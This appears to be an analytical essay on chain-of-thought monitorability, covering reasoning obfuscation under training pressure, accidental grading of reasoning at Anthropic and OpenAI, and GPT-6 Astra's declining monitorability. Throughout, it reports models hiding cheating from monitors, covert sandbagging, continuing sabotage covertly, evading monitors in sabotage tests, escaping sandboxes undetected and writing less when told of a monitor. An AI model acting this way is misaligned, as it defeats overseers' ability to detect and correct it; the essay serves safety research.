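Pressure on a model's reasoning is neither sufficient nor necessary for obfuscation. DeepSeek put pressure on the language of R1's reasoning and got more readable text. Anwar and colleagues kept a monitor in the reward and largely prevented obfuscation by adding another reward. Models also hid their cheating when nobody had penalized their reasoning.

Experiments have supported a narrower claim. If training penalizes visible thoughts of cheating but the task still rewards the cheat, a model that can cheat without writing about it will often learn to do so. OpenAI found this in one of its own reasoning models, and Anwar and colleagues found it in small open models on three tasks. The small models were much weaker than the ones companies sell, and the researchers had made the cheats easy to find, so the experiments are better evidence that this can happen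 than of how common it will be.

Part of this narrowing was published before any of the experiments. Roger's 2022 proviso that the hidden information must be useful is nearly the same as saying that the two rewards conflict, and Yudkowsky's item 27 left room for some real improvement. But neither writer said which kinds of pressure would be harmless or helpful. Korbak and colleagues still listed this as an open question in July 2025, and Kaufmann and colleagues proposed their three categories only after OpenAI's result had been public for months.

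Korbak and colleagues deserve more credit for what they wrote about the other causes in their July 2025 paper. They suggested that pressure on a model's answers might spread to its reasoning, that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important steps, and that a model might hide its reasoning after learning in training that someone monitored it. Researchers later observed all three. The suggestions were hedged, but they named specific effects that could have failed to appear.

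Hardly anyone seems to have predicted the mathematics result, in which the model's reasoning stayed clear but became irrelevant to its answers. Roger came closest, but he expected that rewarding only the answers would make the reasoning unreadable. Korbak and colleagues had warned that harmless-looking text proves little when a task doesn't require written reasoning. Their warning explains the result, but they didn't predict that ordinary training would produce it.

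This also weakens the advice to avoid putting direct training pressure on reasoning. A developer who follows it avoids one cause of hidden cheating, but still has to fix flawed tasks and check whether the reasoning predicts what the model does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* recommends adding a stage of training for informative reasoning to the current practice of protecting reasoning from direct pressure. The paper leaves open whether this would work on naturally occurring failures in stronger models. If it does, the old warning against optimizing a chain of thought was too broad.

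A developer can use the three categories to make new predictions, because the rewards can be compared before training starts. Length penalties would be a good test. They don't mention misbehavior, so many people would have called them orthogonal and expected no harm, yet the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B became less complete. Length penalties may belong in the conflict category, since short reasoning could conflict with a task that needs many steps. But moving them there because of this result only fits the categories to what was already observed. The change would gain support only if researchers then used it to predict correctly which other penalties do the same damage.

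## The accidental grading of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025 that grading a model's reasoning during training might make that reasoning less informative. Experiments on small models can't show what happens when a company does this to its best model in real training, and no company wanted to spoil an expensive model to find out. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had graded the reasoning of released models by mistake, and so had tested the warning.

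### What Anthropic found

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, and a grader is the program or language model that scores it. Anthropic meant to keep chains of thought away from its graders. In December 2025, it amended its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still avoided training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) that a technical error had given graders access to Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought in about 8% of episodes. The tasks involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, though people have since quoted it for all three models.

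Anthropic wrote that it had found several errors in its processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks in a model of this ability, but admitted that the same rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. It did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

Similar incidents had happened earlier. Graders had access to Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to prevent this. METR's questions during an outside review helped the company notice the confusion. A separate technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training.

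In August, Anthropic published new estimates in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes:

| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These are lower bounds. Anthropic wrote that it had believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more. According to Webull, an investing site, Anthropic's new controls aim to keep the share below 0.1%.

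### How hard the mistake was to avoid

Ryan Greenblatt and a colleague at Redwood Research, a safety research group, argued in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little effort. They suggested that someone should have looked at 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that all 100 would be clean is about 1 in 4,000.

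The same check would almost certainly have missed the earlier error in Opus 4.6. For cases like that, they proposed an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in an episode and checks whether the score changes. They estimated that noticing the larger error would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. They guessed that things went wrong inside Anthropic because many teams were building training tasks separately and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, but they called this wild speculation.

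Greenblatt and his colleague worried less about Mythos Preview than about a company making similar mistakes with a dangerous model, at a time when AI systems may be doing much of the development work. They also acknowledged that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it had not been a top priority. Consistent with this, Anthropic wrote in the April report that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect whether it is attempting something harmful.

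One commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, doubted that the error had put any pressure on the reasoning, because the grader for a task such as filling in a spreadsheet only needs to check the spreadsheet. Another replied that a language model used as a grader often has broader instructions, and would naturally mark down an attempt whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat. Anthropic's report supports the reply. In some cases the graders included preference models, which score how good an output seems overall, and the company said this would have applied some supervision to the reasoning.

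The Redwood post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later found that it had made the same kind of mistake.

### How OpenAI looked for damage

OpenAI scanned its past training runs with a system it built to automatically detect training on chains of thought. It found that graders had received the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, which published a review.

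OpenAI first checked whether the reasoning had changed the grades. If it hadn't, training could not have rewarded the model for altering its reasoning. The researchers compared a grader that received the chain of thought with one that didn't. The graders were language models, so slightly rewording their prompts would sometimes change the grades even without access to the reasoning. OpenAI found that giving the grader the reasoning made about as much difference as rewording its prompt.

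The researchers then checked whether the models had become harder to monitor, using the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations. The score covers the tests with hidden changes to a question, as well as tests of whether a monitor can identify the method a model used or some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

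The rerun is the best evidence in the analysis because comparing two runs largely avoids the ambiguity of a score that stays constant during training. Such a score could result from two effects cancelling out, with ordinary training making the model easier to monitor and the exposed grader making it harder to monitor.

OpenAI also trained models with deliberate pressure on their reasoning to see how much it would take to change them. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model. None of the amounts tested changed the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

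OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effects. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

### What the analysis could have missed

Suppose a company exposes the reasoning to the grader in 8% of episodes, and the reasoning changes the grade in 5% of those. The error then affects 0.4% of all episodes, or 4,000 in a run of a million. The effect may be negligible if the changed grades have nothing in common, since some would reward tidier reasoning and others longer reasoning, and much of the pressure would cancel out. But if the model lost reward in all 4,000 episodes for writing that it meant to cheat, training has pushed 4,000 times against the sentences that are most useful for monitoring.

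An average over all the grades can't distinguish these cases. Redwood's reviewer thought that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time. With that much disagreement, OpenAI would not have noticed if the reasoning changed 1% of the grades.

The reviewer described a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked it down only in those episodes. This would involve 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives ten times that number, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such aims while its reasoning stayed the same in every other way, and its monitorability score would not change.

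Finding a change this rare by hand would take a lot of reading. If a model mentions such an aim in one of every thousand chains of thought, someone who reads a thousand of them still has a 37% chance of finding none. OpenAI may have read enough to rule this case out. Its staff told the reviewer that they thought the case unlikely but could not share their reasons.

He estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying thoughts. Even then, he expected that a monitor would probably catch the model if it tried to do something harmful. But people would have lost early evidence of bad aims, and later models might inherit the problem, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones.

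Readers will find the analysis convincing only to the extent that they trust OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but he wrote that the post would not convince anyone who assumed its authors were selecting evidence to make the model look good. Outsiders are in a similar position with Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from what Anthropic had written.

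OpenAI's result therefore rules out a large, general loss of monitorability at the level of training pressure involved in the accident. It is much weaker evidence about rare confessions, which matter most for the theory that models learn to hide their aims.

### How much pressure is enough

OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on a chain of thought would make a model harder to monitor. In *Chain of thought monitoring*, its 2025 account of the penalty experiment, the company had written that models can learn to hide their intent under "strong supervision", without saying how strong. Without a figure, the claim is hard to disprove, as is Goodhart's law, because its defenders can always attribute a harmless accident to too little pressure.

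Claims about doses don't have to be like this. A toxicologist who says that enough of some substance will kill a rat can give the number of milligrams, and other people can check it. For chains of thought, a useful unit would be one episode in which the model lost reward because of a particular kind of thought. The number in a training run is

D = N × e × c

where N is the number of episodes, e the share in which the grader had access to the reasoning, and c the share of those in which that kind of thought lowered the grade. The missing number is the D at which a monitor's recall for such thoughts falls by some stated amount, such as 10 percentage points.

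Suppose planned experiments put the threshold for admissions of cheating at a D of 50,000 (the figures here are invented). A company that discovered an accident with a D of 4,000 should expect little damage. If an accident had a D of 500,000 and the monitor still worked as well as before, the prediction would have failed. Larger models may have different thresholds, so researchers would need to measure the threshold at several model sizes and extrapolate, much as Gao and colleagues did with their formula for best-of-n sampling.

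Redwood's reviewer assumed that weak pressure on many episodes has about the same effect as strong pressure on proportionately fewer, and knew of no strong evidence against this. In the programming experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a small model began to evade the monitor after about 400 training steps in which every episode was under pressure. If only 0.4% of episodes were affected, it would take 100,000 steps to apply the same amount of pressure. Companies train their leading models on such a large scale that even a small affected fraction could still matter. The reviewer guessed that the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure, possibly more than in almost any published experiment.

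OpenAI knows the real figure but keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer called the figure the most important fact missing from the post. Without it, outsiders can't calculate D even roughly, so they couldn't use the accident to test a threshold if someone proposed one.

OpenAI's deliberate experiments are a start. Each one that finds no effect shows that the threshold is higher than the amount of grading pressure tested, at least for the property measured. If researchers keep raising the amount and still find no effect, they will eventually show that the threshold is higher than any pressure a company would apply by accident, and the warning will no longer matter in practice. But a model might learn to drop rare admissions of bad aims much sooner than it learned to sound more confident. The reviewer asked OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties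 like these admissions.

Until someone names a threshold, the accident at OpenAI is very weak evidence either way. Suppose you were 80% confident in the warning, and thought that an accident of this size had a 10% chance of doing visible damage if the warning was right and a 1% chance if it was wrong. Finding no damage should lower your confidence only to about 78%.

### Whether the accidents explain Claude's reasoning

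Claude models had been better than OpenAI's earlier models at shaping their chains of thought when told to. Anthropic's accidental grading of reasoning is a tempting explanation, because a model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning has some incentive to learn to control it.

The main evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task alongside its ordinary work without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models almost never managed this when the chain of thought was long, but Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic described this as a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it wrote, and thought the exposure had plausibly contributed. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no sign that the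 model's reasoning had become less faithful.

But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, by a wider margin than between previous releases, and that alone might make it better at keeping secrets. In a second secret-keeping test, which Anthropic considers closer to how its own staff use the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus 4.6 depending on the setup. Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words.

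*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes another result, which gives the explanation little support. Anthropic had models take over work in which someone had already begun to undermine a research project. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, and what it then did or told the user matched its reasoning much less often, which suggests that it was acting covertly. But the mismatch was visible only because its reasoning still revealed what it was doing, and training against the reasoning should have made the reasoning look innocent too.

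Greenblatt believed that Anthropic's training had in effect put a lot of pressure on Claude's reasoning, and that this largely explained why Claude wrote down less of its thinking than OpenAI's models. But he didn't think the accidents were the main cause. Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, and sometimes reasons in the answer, so training answers to look good could easily affect the reasoning too. Claude may also have learned from examples in which a model had clearly worked something out without writing it down.

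In its own report, Anthropic suggests that Mythos Preview inherited a habit of keeping harmful content out of its reasoning. Early in its training, the model learned to imitate transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones, and some models at the start of this chain had incentives to keep such content out of their reasoning. A habit inherited this way would have been present in Claude models before the 2026 errors, and fixing the graders would not remove it.

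Researchers could test the explanations against each other. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether Claude's control over its reasoning was different on programming tasks, which the larger error hadn't affected. If the accidents caused this control, it should be greatest on the kinds of tasks where graders had access to the reasoning, unless the skill had spread to other tasks.

The August figures allow a second comparison, because exposure fell from 1.4% of episodes in Opus 4.7 to 0.27% in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 should have less control over its reasoning than Opus 4.7 if the accidents were the main cause, and more if growing ability is. However, Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of models with greater exposure, and habits inherited from them would make the difference harder to detect.

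## GPT-6 Astra and the decline of monitorability in 2026

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's evidence about how long readable reasoning might last was fairly encouraging. Guan and colleagues used their 13 evaluations to test how monitorability changes when models reason for longer, receive more reinforcement learning, or start from a larger base model, a network that has only learned to predict text. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the amounts OpenAI was then using for its best models.

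The result for model size was less comforting. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, though it cost more to run. You would expect this if a larger network does more reasoning in each pass and so needs to write less down. OpenAI's summary of the work mentioned a worry that monitorability might be fragile to "even continued scaling".

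### Control over the chain of thought

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of CoT controllability, which is how far a model can shape its own chain of thought when told to. Each task combined an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The 13 reasoning models tested followed the instruction about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their chains of thought often included statements that they were breaking the instruction, followed by further violations. More reinforcement learning reduced controllability.

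OpenAI called this good news, because a model that can't keep to lowercase letters when asked probably can't disguise a plan either. Six months later the company released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported very different results on the same kind of test. Long chains of thought are harder to control than short ones, so these figures cover only those between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

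| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its reasoning. When told not to think about a history question, it described sunlight falling on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. GPT-5.5 and Sol named a likely answer in their reasoning despite the same instruction.

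The rise had begun before Astra. Converted to odds (successes per failure), the percentages rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra, so a feature found only in Astra probably isn't the whole explanation.

AISI found the same pattern with its own version of the test, in which Astra followed the instruction 93% of the time and Sol 48%. Both models' control fell sharply over longer stretches of reasoning.

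Some of this control may come from Astra needing the text less. A model that can answer a history question without written reasoning can write about anything. For safety, it matters more whether Astra can control the text while relying on it to solve a hard problem.

### Less to read

AISI also measured what Astra could do without a chain of thought. In September it estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving contest problems that would take a strong student 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would make the 30.9-minute estimate too high. By December its estimate for Astra had risen to about 40 minutes.

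Users can't turn off Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI had no plans to let them. But a model that can do this much in one pass may also leave a lot out of the reasoning it writes. In OpenAI's standard evaluations, where nobody asks the model to hide anything, Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning than Sol at most lengths, mainly because it wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing.

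An increase in empty chains of thought can make monitoring much less effective, even if the model is as open as before in what it does write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of cheats when there is some reasoning to read and none when there isn't. If the share of empty chains of thought rises from 5% to 40%, the monitor's recall falls from 85.5% to 54%.

OpenAI tried to separate this effect from others by comparing the two models' chains of thought at equal lengths. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in two others. One of these involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so some of the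 information missing from its reasoning appeared in its answers.

OpenAI also gave the models programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating. Sol tended to write that it was getting around a restriction. Astra more often described doing the same thing as ordinary code cleanup. This was similar to the route planner's comment about caching, but it appeared in the reasoning itself. OpenAI thought this was not necessarily deliberate, and attributed most of the difference at short lengths to the monitor's cutoff.

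Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that improvement was real, but some came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less skillfully.

### When researchers asked Astra to hide

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave in secret. In sabotage tests, Astra evaded monitors that read only its reasoning much more often than Sol did, especially when it was set to think briefly. A monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly everything when set to flag anything suspicious. The system OpenAI used to decide when to alert its security team was less reliable.

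Watching a model's actions helps much less with detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake. OpenAI asked Astra and Sol to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

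In another experiment, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while working on a programming task. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw everything always detected the secret work. This is the best evidence that Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity still holds, because Astra could not disguise the writing it needed to solve a problem.

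OpenAI inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't need a chain of thought. Mowshowitz objected that a model could write out the innocent parts of a harmful task and do the incriminating part without writing it down. The mathematics experiment doesn't rule this out, because the work the model wrote out was itself forbidden.

### Britain's December report

In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had concluded from 25 expert interviews that people's ability to oversee AI would probably erode without effective intervention. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor wrote that people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, and that growing capability was the main threat to that ability.

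The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), appeared on December 2 and reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". It covered more than chains of thought because UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also counts actions, outputs and any other evidence that helps people tell what a system is doing toward monitorability.

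In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions and not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models had done so less than 15% of the time. A model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not name, did so 32% of the time.

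The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Pressure on chains of thought doesn't easily explain this result, because the monitor never used them. The models seem to have become better at doing suspicious things without looking suspicious. AISI said that monitoring was still useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. It had no data on how often models control their reasoning like this in ordinary use, because it tested them with explicit instructions.

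### What might have caused the decline

In September, Pachocki gave three reasons why OpenAI was finding it harder to rely on chains of thought. Models had become better at reasoning without words, and better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They also now mixed reasoning with using tools and talking to people and other AIs, so developers had to supervise text that was hard to separate from the reasoning.

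OpenAI followed this with a study of the causes on November 10. As proxies for monitorability, it used controllability and no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing a chain of thought. Better base models and some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability. OpenAI called both proxies imperfect but concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent.

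It judged base models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that lower perplexity reliably goes with more unwritten reasoning. This makes sense because a base model learning to predict the end of a worked solution can't write notes first. Any calculation that improves the prediction has to fit into a single pass, so training rewards the model for doing more of it in that pass.

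This explanation does not depend on a monitor, a penalty or deception. People also stop writing down steps that they can do in their heads. But it accounts better for the shorter chains of thought than for Astra's ability to alternate capital letters across a long one. OpenAI found that controllability and no-CoT capability rose together, so one might help the other, or both might have another cause.

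Pachocki's point about supervision concerns what developers grade during training. With early reasoning models, they could grade only the answer. A modern agent may think, message another agent, run a program, think about the result and then write to a customer, and developers have good reasons to grade those messages. If training rewards tactful messages that avoid admitting anything awkward, the agent's private reasoning may become more guarded too. Korbak and colleagues had listed this indirect pressure as a threat in 2025.

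OpenAI said in the system card that it was "fairly confident" there had been no significant *direct* pressure on Astra's chain of thought. This doesn't rule out indirect pressure, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writing three days later, evidently thought it had contributed. He was less definite than the common summary of OpenAI's view, that "the models just got smarter".

Reinforcement learning is a third possible explanation, and the evidence on it has changed direction. In March, more reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning. Astra got better at this during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. But "more reinforcement learning" is hardly an explanation by itself. The improvement could come from graded messages affecting the reasoning at this stage, or equally from models learning to follow unusual instructions more exactly.

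Training a model on text from other models could pass on their habits. Roger suggested in 2022 that models might learn hidden codes from one another this way, and Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had inherited its reticence from older Claude models. OpenAI's finding that such data can raise controllability makes this more plausible, though a model can inherit control over its text without inheriting a code.

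Models may also have learned about monitors from their training data. By 2026 much had been published about companies monitoring chains of thought, including most of the research discussed here, and small experiments had already shown that a model could learn from documents describing a monitor to conceal its reasoning. One of OpenAI's tests suggests that this may have happened with Astra. Researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. When they didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read the reasoning caught every successful attack. When they added that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote far less and the monitor caught substantially fewer. Nobody had told Astra to hide anything, and Sol did not behave this way.

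Mowshowitz took the shorter reasoning as a sign that Astra knew it was doing something wrong. A more ordinary possibility is that, because OpenAI had ordered the attack, Astra took the remark about a monitor as a hint to stay unnoticed. And a similar remark made little difference when OpenAI added it to the test of deliberate errors.

### Recurrent depth

Astra's architecture was the explanation that got the most attention. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the model, and some people concluded that it was thinking in neuralese. Thomas Larsen, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, said that events were moving faster than in the scenario, which had predicted neuralese for March 2027. He changed his mind within days, after Pachocki gave some figures.

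Pachocki put the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, within a "factor of two" of GPT-4's. If that range also covers Sol, Astra is at most four times as deep as Sol, which would require Sol to be half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep. Doubling the depth of one pass adds about as many consecutive steps as writing one more token, far fewer than a chain of thought of several thousand tokens adds.

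It could still matter when a model answers without writing out its reasoning, because it then has only one pass. The minutes a student would need for a problem also don't measure depth, so a model could conceivably solve much harder problems with only slightly more depth. Raschka questioned whether looping had anything to do with hidden reasoning.

OpenAI's statements on this are consistent because they concern different properties. In September it was confident that architecture had not caused the rise in controllability, and in November it found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT capability. The odds calculation above supports the September statement, as long as Sol didn't already use recurrent depth. Outsiders can't check whether it did.

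The Next Web pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. OpenAI did report it, in far more detail than the law or competition required, and much of the case against Astra comes from OpenAI's own tests.

### Two kinds of doubt

Mowshowitz agreed that capability explained much of the decline, but thought something else must have contributed. Based on the trend and Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to solve five- to nine-minute problems without writing out its reasoning, but AISI estimated about 30 minutes. He also pointed to OpenAI's reversed finding on reinforcement learning, and to the tests in which Astra had become harder to monitor. These mostly involved destructive actions, sabotage and health advice, where someone might hold the model's reasoning against it.

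The last of these is the most interesting, because a model that only needed fewer notes should also write less about harmless subjects. But Mowshowitz acknowledged that the tests also differ in how much reasoning they need, and that capability could still be the whole cause. His argument from the trend is weaker, because AI abilities often improve in jumps, and part of the excess would disappear if Astra had seen some of the problems before.

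He hoped OpenAI was wrong, because if it had accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, it could stop. But if every improvement in a base model makes its reasoning less informative, keeping chains of thought useful may require holding back the improvements or finding a way to counteract that effect.

Greenblatt worried more about what would come next. He wrote in response to the first news reports, before the system card came out, that the use of opaque reasoning "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He thought Astra did a limited amount of it and still relied on text. But he also thought that a company that had begun looping could easily loop more, and that at some point nearly all the reasoning would be unreadable.

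Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Greenblatt was one of the outside investigators. He wrote that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Some people at OpenAI hoped that tools for reading a network's internal numbers would soon serve this purpose instead. Greenblatt didn't expect strong tools of that kind within a year.

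His fear is compatible with OpenAI's account of Astra. Recurrent depth could end monitoring in a later model even if it did almost no harm in this one. Pachocki seems to have shared some of this concern, since he said he had given the figures to prevent a race into unmonitorable models.

### What the decline means for the two theories

If growing capability was the main cause, Goodhart's law doesn't explain the decline in monitorability, because nobody had to turn the reasoning text into a target. Developers rewarded answers and left the reasoning alone, as the 2025 warning advised, but this was not enough to prevent the decline. The advice could still be right, because grading the reasoning might have made the decline worse.

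The older expectation of unwritten thought would become somewhat more plausible again. In item 32 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky described words as only the surface of thinking, and a model that solves a 30-minute problem without words fits that description better than R1 did. The commenter's 2022 prediction to Lanham that readable steps would help only for a while also looks more accurate than it did in 2025.

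The recovery is partial, though. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was compressed and contained more unclear phrases, but that people could generally follow it. Astra still needed to write out its reasoning for the hardest problems, and it couldn't disguise that writing. It could solve more problems without written work, but these results don't show that its unwritten reasoning consists of alien concepts, as Yudkowsky claimed in item 33. Bigger networks doing more per pass could explain the shift without his theory.

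If supervision spilled over from messages to reasoning, that supports the Goodhart argument instead. Korbak and colleagues had described this mechanism more than a year before Astra, and this would be the first time the prediction came true in a leading model during normal training. Pachocki is well placed to know, and his claim that supervised communication was a factor is plausible, but it is not yet an established finding because he published no measurement of how much it contributed.

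If a model hid its reasoning because it had read about monitors, that would support a different view, that a capable model which understands its situation will conceal its plans without being trained to. The decoy experiment is the closest thing to evidence for this in Astra, but one of the most natural explanations for its result is that the model was doing what it was told.

These causes can also work together. As the toy calculation showed, a penalty that teaches a weak model to be honest can teach a stronger one to hide its cheating, if the stronger one can cheat successfully without a chain of thought. Growing no-CoT capability could therefore make the Goodhart warning more important for future models, even if Goodhart's law had nothing to do with Astra's decline.

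### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation leads you to expect something slightly different:

| Possible cause | What you would expect if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| More ability without writing | Astra is as easy to monitor as Sol on tasks that are equally far beyond what each can do unwritten |
| Supervised messages | A copy trained without graded messages stays easier to monitor |
| Reinforcement learning in general | Monitorability falls steadily during training, whichever outputs developers grade |
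| Training data about monitors | A copy trained without such documents doesn't shorten its reasoning when told of a monitor |
| Recurrent depth | A copy without looping loses much of the gain in unwritten reasoning |

Testing whether capability explains the decline needs no new training. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on the same tasks, but a task that is easy for Astra may be hard for Sol. Researchers could instead give each model problems that take ten times as long as those it can solve without writing out its reasoning. If the gap in monitorability disappeared, capability would be a sufficient explanation. If Astra still left out what a monitor needs, something else must also have changed what it writes. The two tests in which Astra remained less monitorable at equal reasoning lengths hint at this, but length is only a rough guide to how much a model needed to write.

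To test the effect of supervised messages, a company would have to train two models that differed only in whether it graded their messages. OpenAI has rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to measure the effect of accidental grading, so it knows how to do this. Running the same test with a model the size of Astra would be extremely expensive, and a smaller model might not be capable enough to show the effect.

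Anwar and colleagues found that rewarding informative reasoning helped models whose reasoning had deteriorated for three different reasons, and also helped some whose reasoning nobody had damaged. So if the reward worked on Astra, it would be useful, but developers still wouldn't know what had gone wrong.

The easiest useful evidence to produce would be a graph of base models' perplexities against the longest problems that the finished models can solve without writing out their reasoning. draganover asked every leading company to publish these figures, as OpenAI has done. The companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text and adjust for their different tokenizers. If Claude and Gemini models fell on the same line as Astra, despite different architectures and supervision, better prediction would explain most of the rise in unwritten reasoning. If Astra stood well above the line,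 Mowshowitz would have good reason to keep looking for another cause.
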